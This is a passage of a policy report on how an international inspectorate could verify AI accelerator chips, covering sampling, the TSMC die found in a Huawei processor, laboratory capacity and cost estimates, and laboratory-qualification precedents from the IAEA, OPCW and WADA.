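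Training on artificial images may be safer. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) uses a few real images to generate artificial ones that look like real microscope images but heavily distort the circuit. A program trained only on the artificial images traced circuits in real images more accurately than one trained on the limited set of real images. The paper suggests that a fab could train such a program and give it to testing facilities it doesn't trust. An inspectorate should be wary of using a program supplied this way, because the fab could train it to overlook a particular circuit. The inspectorate would first need to try the program on its own test dies. The method also protects only the training images, since whoever analyses the sample still sees the real chip.

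**Instruments that both sides have checked.** The inspectors fear a microscope that displays stored pictures of a compliant die, and the operator fears one with a hidden memory. Arms-control researchers who faced the same problem with warhead measurements proposed random selection. The host supplies ten copies of a device, and the inspectors pick one to use and take the other nine apart. If the host has tampered with one copy, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors use that copy. The host can examine the chosen copy again afterwards.

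Buying ten electron microscopes would be extravagant, since Flashbots puts the price of a precise one at hundreds of thousands of dollars. The parties could instead apply the method only to the detector electronics and the computer, and check the rest of the microscope by imaging a die that the inspectorate supplies, with features the host has never seen.

Flashbots also suggests that microscopes could cryptographically sign their images, which would make the images harder to fake. A signature can show which microscope took an image, but not whether the sample was the right die.

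The parties can thoroughly examine a die of one design, agree that the design complies, and store other dies from the same wafer under joint seal as references. Later samples then only have to match these references. Software compares images of the sample with images of a reference die and reports whether the differences exceed an agreed tolerance, so nobody has to interpret the circuit or hand over design files. Each comparison uses up a reference die unless the laboratory keeps the reference images, encrypted with a key from each side.

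An operator could defeat comparison with a reference by building the violation into the reference. Flashbots raises the same objection to comparing chips with each other, because no chip would stand out if they all contained the same malicious circuit. To avoid that, someone has to trace the reference to a design that people can audit. Flashbots outlines a committee that would receive the layout and process kit, then state publicly that the layout follows from the published circuit and that an image of the chip matches the layout. But the fab would pick the committee, which limits how much anyone else can trust it.

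Checking that a scanned layout agrees with the code for the design is also difficult, and Baker and colleagues list it among the open research problems. Re-running the design software doesn't easily solve this, because its output can vary from run to run and a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

An operator would need a new reference for each revision of a chip, and might explain away a mismatch as a revision it forgot to register. The agreement should treat an unregistered revision as a violation.

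When the laboratory has finished its analysis, a witness from the operator's side can watch the staff crush or dissolve what is left of the samples and tick each die off the map that both sides signed when they cut the wafer. This count accounts for whole dies but could miss a small fragment, and weighing the remains wouldn't reveal the loss either. One square millimetre of full-thickness wafer weighs about 2 milligrams, while sawing turns roughly 8 milligrams of silicon into dust for every accelerator die.

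A guilty operator will press for early destruction, so the staff should keep the remains until the deadline for disputes has passed.

Baker and colleagues propose speeding up analysis by using a separate copy of the chip for each layer and scanning all the copies at once. Having different laboratories analyse different layers could also protect secrets. Chip designers have tried a similar approach called split manufacturing, which was promoted by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. One fab prints the transistors and another adds the wiring, so a fab the designer doesn't trust never holds the whole design.

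Dividing a chip's layers between laboratories is less secure than it sounds. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2019) describes the standard attack on split manufacturing, in which the first fab tries to work out the complete circuit from the transistor layers. The researchers proposed locking those layers with a secret key, and believed theirs was the first scheme with a formal proof of security against that attack. An ordinary accelerator has no such lock, so the laboratory with the transistor layers might reconstruct much of the rest. That laboratory would also see most of the fab's process secrets. An operator could also hide a change that looks innocent in each layer and matters only when the layers are combined.

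Whichever of these limits the parties choose, witnesses to the analysis will learn things too. *BlindMarket* (2026), which deals with companies that want to test a circuit design before buying it, notes that private information leaks in both directions. The operator's witness would see where the inspectors look, and the operator could put the differences in its next prohibited chip somewhere else. A witness from the host state might see a foreign customer's design that the state has no right to. The customer could send its own representative, or the agreement could let witnesses watch only the custody of the dies, with the screens turned away.

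### The case for a neutral verifier

A neutral body could look at everything and tell each side only what the agreement allows. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*. They find that no single technique gives enough protection and recommend several layers of defence, with the strongest assurance for the chips whose compromise would do the most harm. They write that neutral third-party verification authorities and privacy-preserving data sharing "can help overcome industry opacity". They hope shared mechanisms could operate across jurisdictions, even between geopolitical rivals.

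If only the most powerful accelerators faced full layer removal, most designs would be spared it, and a phone-chip designer would have little to fear from an infrared picture. Tiers can help, but the hard decisions would still be who appoints the authority, who pays it, and what happens when a government tells it to hand over its images.

Flashbots offers a partial answer in a protocol for chips that users need to trust. Many verifiers register, including universities, non-profit groups and companies from different countries, and the protocol assigns each chip to one of them at random. A second verifier checks every reported fault. The protocol also has a random share of the chips that passed rechecked, to catch lazy or bribed verifiers. It assumes that analysis leaves the chip intact. If the analysis were destructive, the second verifier would need a matched die.

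The number of accusations required for a finding affects both how easily a guilty operator can escape and how easily an innocent one can be framed. Suppose three verifiers examine matched dies, and each has an independent 10% chance of secretly working for the operator. If one accusation is enough for a finding, a guilty operator escapes only when all three are corrupt, a chance of 0.1%. But if each verifier instead has a 10% chance of working for a rival state, an innocent operator can be framed 27% of the time under the same rule. If a finding needs two accusations out of three, either kind of corruption succeeds about 2.8% of the time. A single accusation could still trigger the opening of the reserve.

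There are good arguments against relying on neutral verifiers at all. A body that holds images of every leading chip would be a prime target for espionage, and a single compromised employee could put every operator at risk. A verifier can also lose its neutrality if it comes to depend on fees from the fabs it examines or on the goodwill of the state where it is based. Flashbots expects resistance from the fabs too. TSMC or Samsung might stop making a company's chips on their best processes if the company let someone publish proofs about images of those chips. A treaty could forbid such retaliation, but violations would be hard to prove.

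Some secrets may be too important to expose to verification. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that a verification scheme might be reasonable for road traffic data but impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. A leading fab's process is more like the formula than like traffic data.

### Letting machines see the images

If no person can be trusted with the images, a computer that both sides trust could analyse them and release only the result. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, a data centre that rival states verify together and that runs computations without revealing their contents. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on AI in data centres this way within a few years, given serious effort and special hardware. They call the underlying difficulty the transparency-security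 tradeoff, in which the openness needed to prove compliance seems to make a state less secure. They also discuss a "Who watches the watchers?" problem with private evaluations.

Cryptography can go further for design files. BlindMarket, a research system, lets a buyer check the properties of a circuit design before purchase without seeing the design or relying on a trusted third party. An inspectorate could use such a check to confirm that a declared design contains the required control. It would still have to show that the silicon matches the file, which requires examining the chip under a microscope.

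Baker and colleagues also point out that privacy-preserving technology is secure only if it runs on hardware that the verifier has other reasons to trust, and here that hardware is chips. They add that most of the research problems they list were receiving little or no work in early 2025, partly because few people plan for a designer, a manufacturer and a government all colluding.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a way for rival blocs to share a device without trusting each other's chips. Each bloc supplies a processor built to the same specification, every result passes through both, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A third country could rely on the pair as long as the two blocs didn't collude. The part that compares the results still needs an enclosure that everyone trusts. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might be several enclosures from different blocs, one inside another.

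Old processors could compare the chip images. The 130-nanometre process with an open design kit belongs to the generation used in desktop computers in the early 2000s, and inspectors could check such chips with Huang's infrared method. If one machine read 100 megabytes per second, it would take about four days to read a 32-terabyte layer, and twenty machines could handle a whole chip in that time. Nobody seems to have built such a system, and its software would need to tolerate ordinary manufacturing variation while still catching small deliberate changes.

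## Which laboratories could analyse advanced chips, and how many samples they could handle

Any laboratory used must be able to examine leading-edge chips, which a few commercial laboratories already do for paying customers. In 2024 one of them found that a Chinese AI processor contained a die that its fab was not allowed to supply. This is probably the closest anyone has come to a laboratory finding against a fab. The account relies on press reports and the laboratory's own statements, and the capacity estimates below are calculated from stated assumptions.

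### A TSMC die in a Huawei processor

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies design. Since September 2020, US rules have barred it from making chips for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. Most observers therefore assumed that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was making Huawei's AI accelerator, the Ascend 910B.

TechInsights, a research firm in Ottawa, bought a Huawei accelerator card and ground down its 910B processor, according to heise online's *Surprise*. Its analysts had earlier traced a Huawei phone processor to SMIC, but this time they identified the technology as TSMC's. Bloomberg (2024) first reported this, citing unnamed people who knew of the teardown. TechInsights (2025) later confirmed that it had analysed the 910B's package and die.

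According to heise online, the finding left three possible explanations. Huawei might have stockpiled the dies before the ban, TSMC might still be making them for Huawei or for a go-between, or SMIC might have copied TSMC's technology more closely than anyone expected. Stockpiling was plausible because Huawei had reportedly hoarded chips in 2020, and in late 2023 it launched a laptop with a processor that TSMC had made three years earlier. TSMC had also made the older Ascend 910, according to TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis*. Identifying the fab was not enough, because whether the ban applied depended on when TSMC made the die and for whom.

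The die found on a Huawei processor matched chips that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain, had ordered from TSMC, as Freifeld and Potkin reported in *TSMC suspended shipments to China firm after chip found on Huawei processor*. TSMC alerted the US government and stopped shipping to Sophgo. Huawei said it had produced nothing through TSMC since the 2020 rules, and Sophgo denied having done business with Huawei, according to Taipei Times (2024).

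TSMC had good reason to help, since it faced penalties if it kept supplying a front company. An operator that was cheating would not search its order book for inspectors, who would need their own copy of the production records to get as far.

The United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, according to Verdict. That April, sources told Reuters that TSMC could have to pay $1 billion or more (Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, 2025). RAND researcher Lennart Heim estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million matching chips (BusinessWorld, *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*), while the Institute for Progress estimates over two million. On either estimate, most of the dies had probably left the fab before anyone opened the card.

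Under the Foundry Due Diligence Rule of early 2025, fabs and packaging companies had to presume that any chip made on a 14/16 nm or finer process was a controlled AI processor unless an exemption applied. From May 2025 it was doubtful whether the government would enforce the rule, and the chairman of a congressional committee later wrote to demand that it do so, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. A further rule with a similar presumption took effect on 19 November 2026, and TSMC reportedly held back several shipments while it checked its customers' paperwork, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026).

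These rules put the burden of proof on the fab and its customers, so a government that can fine the fab can enforce them without opening a chip. An inspectorate with no such power over the host state would still need samples.

A year later, TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples of Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). TSMC replied that this was the same die as in October 2024 and not a more recent one, Notebookcheck reported. Many dies are marked with a year, but it is usually the year of the design, which a fab can keep making for years.

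### Buying a chip instead of taking one

TechInsights bought a card, so it did not have to ask Huawei or TSMC for a sample. Neither company knew which card it would buy, so neither could prepare a decoy or delay a delivery. The purchase also required no visa, clean-room suit or agreement on who could touch a wafer. Other laboratories could repeat the analysis without a reserve sample by buying another card, at least while the product was on sale.

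Nobody documents a chip's journey from the fab to the seller. Investigators in Texas broke up a smuggling ring in 2025 that had allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Labels and invoices are therefore weak evidence of where a chip came from or when it was made. A rival state could also plant a genuine chip from old stock to incriminate a fab.

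Buying chips is also a poor way to sample them, because it reaches only chips that are for sale. A state that made prohibited accelerators for its own data centres would have no reason to sell any.

An inspectorate could still buy chips on the market as well as visiting fabs. It would buy through several agents in different countries, film the opening of each parcel, and keep a second chip from each seller under seal. It could then compare the designs of these chips with those sampled at the fab. A design that is common on the market but never appears in the fab's lots would suggest a production line that the inspectors haven't seen, which custody of a wafer can't reveal.

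### Quick checks and full imaging

Some questions about a chip take much less work to answer than others. In a quick check, analysts measure the die, read its markings and photograph its floorplan, the arrangement of its large blocks. They usually also cut through one spot and measure the transistors and wires under an electron microscope, which shows the process generation. TechInsights' *Enflame S60 AI Accelerator Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2026) covers all of these for a Chinese accelerator that TSMC made on a 6 nm-class process. It also describes the stack of metal layers and the type of memory cell, and estimates the manufacturing cost.

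Full imaging, which covers every layer across the whole die, takes far more work. Electrical testing can't replace it because a chip with billions of transistors has too many possible states to test. Such testing typically verifies only function and operating limits, according to Kimura, Waite and colleagues (2021) in *Applied Failure Analysis Tools and Techniques Toward Integrated Circuit Trust and Assurance*.

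The best published cost estimates come from *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), by a working group of NDIA, the US defence industry's trade association. It estimated that imaging a chip's layers and comparing them with the design cost $100,000 to $500,000, and about $200,000 for a 14 nm die measuring 5 by 5 mm. The work typically used up about five chips, though analysts sometimes needed only one.

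| Analysis | What it can find | Published time | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared image through the back | Die size, large blocks | Seconds per square millimetre, so about an hour for a large accelerator | None |
| Floorplan and cross-section | Markings, process generation, number and type of blocks | None | None |
| Imaging every layer and comparing with the design | Added, missing or altered circuits | None | $100,000–500,000 in 2017 |

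Comparing each image with the matching layer of the design file takes less work than reconstructing an unknown circuit, because the software only has to look for differences. But the laboratory needs that file, and the printed chip never matches it exactly. Before making masks, the fab adjusts the shapes to offset printing distortions and adds filler metal to keep each layer flat. An operator could hide a small change among these adjustments, so the inspectorate would also need the adjusted file, which the fab would guard even more closely.

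An accelerator die of 800 square millimetres is 32 times as large as the one that cost $200,000 to image. If the cost rose in proportion to area, imaging the larger die would cost $6.4 million. The cost probably rises more slowly, because part of it goes to working out how to strip the layers of an unfamiliar process. A laboratory can reuse that method on the next die.

No published source seems to give the time for full imaging of a modern accelerator, but the number of pixels allows a rough estimate. At 5 nm per pixel, 15 layers of an 800 square millimetre die take 480 trillion pixels. An electron microscope that recorded 20 million pixels a second would need about 280 days. The wires in the upper layers are thicker, so analysts could photograph ten of the layers at 20 nm per pixel and cut the time to about 100 days. Finishing in 25 days would then take four microscopes, or one of the newer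 machines that scan with dozens of beams at once.

Analysts can also draw the wrong conclusion from a quick check. In early 2026 TechInsights listed the Enflame chip on its website under a US export classification that implied TSMC might have broken the law. After NBC News asked about it, the classification changed to "to be determined" and then disappeared, according to World Journal's *代工中國AI晶片關鍵組件傳觸美出口管制紅線 台積電回應了*. TSMC said the chip did not meet the criteria for control, and TechInsights said its analysis was unfinished. Nobody seems to have disputed that TSMC made the chip. A chip inspectorate would do better to ask laboratories only for measurements and apply the agreement's limits itself.

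### Who can do the work

Names of process generations, such as "7 nm", are labels that no longer correspond to the size of any feature on the chip. The smallest generation a laboratory has published on is still a useful sign of its skill, but most of this work is confidential, so the laboratory may be able to analyse smaller ones. Unsourced claims in the table and the paragraphs after it are based on general knowledge of the field.

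| Laboratory | Country | Ownership | Smallest generation in published work | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechInsights | Canada | Private | 3 nm, in phone processors | Sells to fabs, chip designers and governments |
| MA-tek and iST, failure-analysis companies | Taiwan | Listed companies | Reports go to clients | Fabs are their main customers |
| Laboratories inside TSMC, Samsung and Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | The operators | Their own newest processes, mostly unpublished | They belong to the inspected firms or their competitors |
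| MicroNet Solutions | United States | Private | 14 nm, as its president told NDIA's group | Probably works for US defence customers |
| Joint Federated Assurance Center | United States | Department of Defense | Unpublished | Military laboratories of one state |
| Battelle, with the Air Force Research Laboratory | United States | Non-profit contractor and the military | None given by Kimura and colleagues | Same |
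| Ruhr University Bochum and a Max Planck institute | Germany | Public | 28 nm | Few |
| Paul Scherrer Institute | Switzerland | Public | 7 nm, a tiny fragment | Few, but many scientists share its X-ray source |

TechInsights comes closest to what an inspectorate needs. It has examined chips from several countries and publishes quickly. But it markets products to foundries, chip designers, equipment makers and governments, so it would often be judging its own customers. Its findings would also have commercial value, so the firm would need to keep its treaty work separate from its subscriber reports.

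Chipmakers' own laboratories probably have the most skilled analysts, because they take faulty chips apart every day to find out what went wrong. They could not examine a competitor's wafer without a good deal of trust on both sides, but they could help in other ways, such as training other analysts or making test dies with known faults.

The Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC) pools the hardware and software expertise of the US military's laboratories. NDIA's group expected it to help develop layer-by-layer analysis for defence, but found the plans for extending this to industry less clear. A JFAC laboratory would face the same complaint that Iraq made about the American laboratory in Maryland, and few people in Beijing would believe an accusation against a Chinese fab based on its findings.

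The German researchers published the most useful error rates. In 2023 they compared microscope images of four chips, from 90 nm to 28 nm, with design files that colleagues had secretly altered. They found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three they missed were all on the 28 nm chip. They also had about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million standard cells, the small building blocks of a circuit. A large accelerator has billions of cells, so at that rate analysts would have to check hundreds of thousands of false alarms per die. Better software would reduce the number, but the much smaller features on a leading-edge chip could increase it.

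X-ray ptychography could in principle image a chip without destroying it, but it is very slow. In 2024 the Swiss team reported imaging part of a 7 nm processor at a resolution of about 4 nm, recording 14,000 points a second. The team had to cut out a tiny piece of the chip to image it that finely. At that speed and resolution, imaging all the circuitry of an 800 square millimetre die would take over 100,000 years, assuming the circuitry is 5 micrometres thick. At a resolution of 20 nm and the same speed, a patch a tenth of a millimetre square would take about five days. That could be worthwhile for settling a dispute over one small circuit, if time is available on the synchrotron that produces the X-rays. Only a few synchrotrons, including one at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, do this kind of work on chips.

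Every laboratory in the table is in the United States or in a country that usually sides with it on chip controls. Chinese laboratories probably have many of the same skills, though they seem to have published less on foreign leading-edge chips. An agreement between rival blocs would need some Chinese laboratories in the network and a mutually accepted way to qualify laboratories.

### How many imaging lines an inspectorate would need

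Call an imaging line a set of equipment and staff that can fully image one chip at a time. If *N* is the number of samples a year and *d* the days each one takes, the number of lines needed is

*N* × *d* / 365

If the fabs under inspection made 5 million devices a year and inspectors sampled one in a thousand, laboratories would have 5,000 samples to analyse each year. At an illustrative 25 days per sample on one line, that would take about 340 lines running every day of the year, or about 430 if each line stood idle a fifth of the time for repairs and holidays.

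The 5 million is an assumption. Published volumes for particular groups of chips give a sense of the range:

| Chips | Number | Samples at 1 in 1,000 | Lines at 25 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less advanced AI chips that US firms may sell to Chinese buyers, according to The Korea Times | About 880,000 | 880 | 60 |
| Matching TSMC dies, on Heim's estimate | Nearly 3 million | 3,000 | 205 |
| Illustrative yearly output | 5 million | 5,000 | 342 |

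TSMC made the dies in the second row over more than one year, so the yearly load would have been lower. Worldwide output of AI accelerators is probably well above any of these numbers. Chinese companies alone ordered more than 2 million of one Nvidia model, the H200, for 2026, according to Asia Financial's *TSMC, Korean Firms 'Can Send Chipmaking Tools to China Plants'*.

Nobody publishes a count of existing lines. NDIA's group listed the ability of service companies to scale up as an unsolved problem. Together, the laboratories in the table could probably handle only a small fraction of 5,000 full analyses a year. That many analyses would also be hard to fund. At $200,000 to $500,000 each, they would cost $1 billion to $2.5 billion a year, several times what the IAEA spends on safeguards.

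Quick checks change the total a great deal. The next table is based on guesses that a quick check occupies a line for one day and that imaging only the required control and its surroundings takes three days. The last column uses the odds formula from the discussion of swaps, and assumes that no swap succeeds and that analysts recognise every altered device they fully examine.

| Plan for 5,000 samples | Lines | Chance of catching 1,000 devices with a hidden change in the control |
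|---|---|---|
| Full imaging of every sample | 342 | 63% |
| Quick check of every sample | 14 | 0% |
| Quick check of every sample, full imaging of 100 | 21 | 2% |
| Quick check of every sample, plus imaging of the control in every sample | 55 | 63% |

All four plans have the same 63% chance of catching a violation if it is a larger or faster design that shows in the floorplan. The 100 full analyses would cost $20 million to $50 million at NDIA's prices, which an international body could afford. But they would add little to the chance of catching a hidden change, because the laboratories would fully image only one device in 50,000. The last plan restores that chance with about a sixth as many lines, but only if the change lies in the area the analysts look at. An operator could put it somewhere else, so the inspectorate would still want some full analyses at random.

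Taking one sample from each production lot, a rate that NDIA's group suggested, would help more than buying microscopes. If a wafer yields 40 saleable accelerators, a lot of 25 wafers yields 1,000, and 5 million devices come from 5,000 lots. Sampling one device per lot is therefore the same workload as sampling one device in a thousand. But if an operator fills a whole lot with 1,000 prohibited devices, the sample from that lot is certain to be one of them. The chance of catching one drops back to 63% only if the operator spreads the prohibited devices one to a lot, which would be very awkward to do with masks.

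A hidden change also has to be in the masks, unless the operator makes it later with fuses or by altering the doping. Inspectors could therefore reserve full imaging for the first lot from each new set of masks. Fabs replace worn masks from time to time, as NDIA's group notes, and each replacement is a chance to alter the design. Inspectors would have to watch each replacement or rely on the operator's records of it.

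An H200 costs around $27,000, according to Reuters' sources cited by Asia Financial, so 5,000 of them would cost about $135 million, more than the 100 full analyses. For layout checks, taking faulty dies at the fab would avoid most of that expense. If a second laboratory had to check each finding on matched dies, the plan with 100 full analyses would need about 41 lines, or ten laboratories with roughly four lines each.

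## Qualifying laboratories and checking their work

Ten laboratories with four imaging lines each would be of little use to an inspectorate if governments did not believe their reports, so someone has to decide which laboratories are good enough and keep checking them. Nobody appears to do this for chip analysis across rival countries, but nuclear inspectors, chemical-weapons inspectors and sports drug testers have done it for decades. The accounts below of anti-doping accreditation, the electronics standards and the Salisbury dispute are based on general knowledge. The test for chip laboratories is a proposal built on these models.

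### How the IAEA qualifies laboratories

According to the IAEA, the 26 laboratories of the NWAL in 2025 were in Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Hungary, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Commission as a further member. *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* (Balsley, Humphrey and Baude, 2024) gives 25 laboratories in twelve states and the Commission. The Savannah River National Laboratory's page *Network of Analytical Laboratories* gives 26 in 14 countries, probably because it counts the Commission as a country.

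Seven of the laboratories are American. Six of these belong to the Department of Energy and one to the armed forces. The United Kingdom has two, at Preston and Aldermaston, according to UKNNL's *Recognised on the World Stage* (2026).

The IAEA qualifies laboratories for particular tasks. Savannah River National Laboratory (SRNL) lists five areas: environmental samples, nuclear material, material characterisation, heavy water, and a group that covers reference materials and quality control. SRNL is qualified for nuclear material and reference materials. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, also in the US, has analysed environmental samples since 1998 and more recently qualified to make microscopic test particles, as Brim (2023) describes. A chip inspectorate could likewise qualify laboratories separately for counting computing blocks and for comparing wiring with a design file, because a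 laboratory that does the first reliably may be poor at the second.

The IAEA's own laboratories at Seibersdorf analyse nearly all the nuclear material samples, but they have capacity for no more than 20% of the environmental ones. Member states' laboratories analyse the rest, so the IAEA relies most on outside laboratories for the samples that could reveal an undeclared programme.

A government usually proposes a laboratory for the IAEA's network. Agency staff look at the laboratory's equipment and procedures, the laboratory analyses test samples whose content the agency knows, and the two sides sign an agreement when the results are good enough. Balsley and colleagues put the usual time at two to five years. Chip laboratories might qualify faster, since some already do this work commercially, but if an agreement on chips took effect before any had qualified, there would be nowhere to send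 the first samples.

After qualifying laboratories, the IAEA regularly has several of them measure the same material and compares the results. These comparisons need reference materials with known content, which are hard to make for particle analysis because it measures single microscopic grains. Savannah River makes grains containing precisely known amounts of uranium or plutonium, and is one of three programmes worldwide that the IAEA has qualified to do so. For chips, the equivalent would be a die for which every deviation from the design file is known, and nobody seems to supply such dies.

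The network lacks capacity. Balsley and colleagues report that the number of environmental samples doubled in a decade, from about 300 to about 600 a year, while the number of laboratories hardly grew. The IAEA's figure for 2012 was more than 400 swipes, so the true growth may have been smaller. By 2024 an average sample took a month longer to process than in 2019, mostly because the laboratories could not handle them any faster.

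Individual laboratories analyze small numbers of samples. The University of Western Australia joined in 2012 and later increased its contribution from 20 samples a year to 40, according to Microscopy Australia, the research network it belongs to. It is the only university laboratory qualified for the work, and its 40 samples are about 7% of the yearly total of 600.

The IAEA also relies on governments to pay for improvements. Its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists 17 capabilities for which it most needs outside support. One is assuring the quality of the network's analysis, and another is maintaining the network and adding capacity for environmental samples. By contrast, according to Rozmaric, Wernsperger and colleagues, 16 radionuclide laboratories analyse samples for a fee for the test-ban treaty's monitoring system, which is designed to detect nuclear explosions.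 Fees would suit commercial chip laboratories, which have paying customers waiting for the same microscopes.

### Designated laboratories for chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that inspectors send away. The OPCW chooses them from a list that it revises as laboratories pass or fail its tests.

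A laboratory joins the list under rules set out in the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). It must:

- hold accreditation to the international laboratory standard ISO/IEC 17025, or an equivalent, for the analysis of chemical warfare agents;
- have taken part in at least three of the last five OPCW proficiency tests;
- have scored three A's, or two A's and a B, in its last three.

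After that, a laboratory must normally take a test every calendar year. If it does badly, the OPCW suspends it or removes it from the list, and stops sending it real samples. In August 2024 the list had 30 laboratories from 25 states, one of them suspended, according to the OPCW (2024). By March 2026 it had 29 from 24 states, with four suspended. Those four are probably the laboratories in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, which received the only recent C's and D's.

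The OPCW runs about two tests a year. In the fifty-eighth, from October 2025 to March 2026, a South Korean laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one helped to judge the results (OPCW, 2026). Participants had to find seven chemicals in the samples without knowing which of the very large number relevant to the convention they were. Each participant receives two sets of bottles, according to a presentation by Atas, each with a sample, a control and a blank made of the same background material. The blank lets analysts check that a trace did not come from the material itself.

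| Rating | Laboratories | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | Proved all seven chemicals |
| B | 8 | Proved six |
| C | 3 | Proved more than they missed |
| D | 2 | Proved fewer than half |

These are the 25 regular participants. A chemical counts as proved only if the laboratory names it correctly and supplies enough data. Hungary's laboratory named all seven chemicals but got a D because its data were insufficient for every one. A chip test should use the same scoring rule, because a laboratory that reports the right design but can't show the images behind its answer would be no help in a dispute with an operator.

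The list is also politically mixed. Both Chinese laboratories, both Russian ones, the Iranian one, Britain's Porton Down and the American Lawrence Livermore laboratory all earned an A in the same round. Their governments disagree on much else, but they all let the OPCW test their laboratories and publish the grades. This is the most encouraging precedent for chips, although the OPCW had a treaty, a budget and its own laboratory before it could run its first test.

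Laboratories that fall short must explain the cause in writing and say what they have changed, or the OPCW bars them from the next test. The separate list for blood and urine samples has stricter rules. According to Defence Connect's *DST pursues technology to eliminate chemical weapons*, a laboratory needs two consecutive passes to join the list and loses its place after one later failure.

### Anti-doping accreditation and general standards

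WADA accredits about 30 laboratories to analyse athletes' samples. A candidate needs ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation, then completes a probationary period of test samples and a final examination with assessors present. Once accredited, it receives more test samples every year. Some are identified as tests, while double-blind samples arrive through the ordinary channel under an athlete's code number, so the laboratory doesn't know they are tests.

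Double-blind samples are the best test of a laboratory's routine work, because a laboratory that knows it is being tested can assign its best analyst. WADA also penalises a false positive more heavily than a missed substance. A chip inspectorate would probably want to do the same, because a false accusation against a large fab could break up the agreement, while the next sample may still reveal a missed violation.

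These checks did not prevent the misconduct at the Sochi laboratory in 2014, because the problem was the staff's loyalty, not their skill. WADA has since required laboratories to be operationally independent of the anti-doping organisations they serve. The rule is sensible, but an assessor can check who a laboratory reports to much more easily than whether a security service is giving it instructions.

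**General accreditation.** ISO/IEC 17025 applies to laboratories of every kind, from water testing to crash testing. According to the IAEA training lecture *L13 Process Requirements*, it covers how a laboratory validates its methods, handles the items it receives, keeps technical records, estimates uncertainty, reports results and deals with complaints. A chip laboratory that met the standard would have a record of how each die was handled and a written procedure for each instrument, which would help a good deal with custody inside the building.

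Accreditation also makes it easier for one country to accept another's test reports, which is the main reason companies pay for it. But the accreditor is usually national. The IAEA's *Basic concepts for accreditation* describes a system with one accreditation body per country, linked by regional and world associations. A Chinese body would accredit a Chinese laboratory, and if the US government doubted the laboratory, it might doubt the accreditor too.

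Assessors check whether a laboratory follows a validated method, but no agreed method exists for finding a small hidden change in a leading-edge chip. A laboratory could be certified to measure line widths without having shown that it can find an altered circuit. The inspectorate would need its own test of that ability.

**Counterfeit-electronics standards.** Buyers of parts for aircraft and weapons worry about old chips sold as new and cheap chips sold as better ones. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the best-known test standard, AS6171. It covers visual inspection, X-ray imaging, chemical checks of coatings, opening the package and electrical tests, with more tests for riskier parts. These tests would be useful for chips that an inspectorate buys on the open market, where sellers may have changed the labels.

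They would add little for wafers taken from a fab, because a decoy wafer and a prohibited accelerator are both genuine products and would pass.

### The control sample in the Salisbury case

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. At Britain's request, a team from the OPCW collected its own samples and sent them to designated laboratories. On 12 April the OPCW announced that the results confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical.

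Two days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said he had seen the findings of the Swiss laboratory at Spiez. He said it had found traces of BZ, a drug that incapacitates people usually without killing them, and that the OPCW had left this out. He added that the United States and Britain had possessed BZ and that Russia never had. He was implying that someone other than Russia had poisoned the Skripals, and with a different chemical.

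The OPCW answered on 18 April at a meeting of its Executive Council. Its director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, said that two laboratories had correctly reported 3Q, a chemical used to make BZ, in a control sample. The OPCW's own laboratory had prepared the sample as a routine quality check, and it had nothing to do with the material from Salisbury.

The control worked as a check on the laboratories. Both found a chemical that the OPCW knew was in it, which makes it more credible that they would also have found anything unexpected in the real samples. But the result leaked without the key identifying the control bottle, and for four days it looked like a suppressed finding.

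Anyone who distrusted the OPCW could also say that it had invented the control after the leak. The inspectorate in a chip agreement could prevent that objection. Before shipping a batch, it would list the controls and their contents in a file and give every party a digest of that file. If a result leaked, the inspectorate would open the file, and the digest would prove that the list predated the analysis.

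The leak was more damaging because 3Q is linked to a real weapon with a history in particular countries, which suggested a rival explanation. This problem is harder to avoid with chips, because a control has to look like an ordinary sample and so must be a die from a real fab. If a report that the die is prohibited leaks, it will look like a finding against that fab. Using only designs that the fab has stopped making would limit the harm, but an experienced analyst might recognise them as tests.

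It is not publicly known how the Swiss result reached Moscow. On 13 April 2018, the day before Lavrov spoke, the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers it had caught beside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. They had tickets to Switzerland. Russia denied spying, and there is no public proof that the two events are connected. The episode still suggests that an inspectorate should treat the laboratories' networks, and its own, as targets from the first sample.

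### A proficiency test for chips

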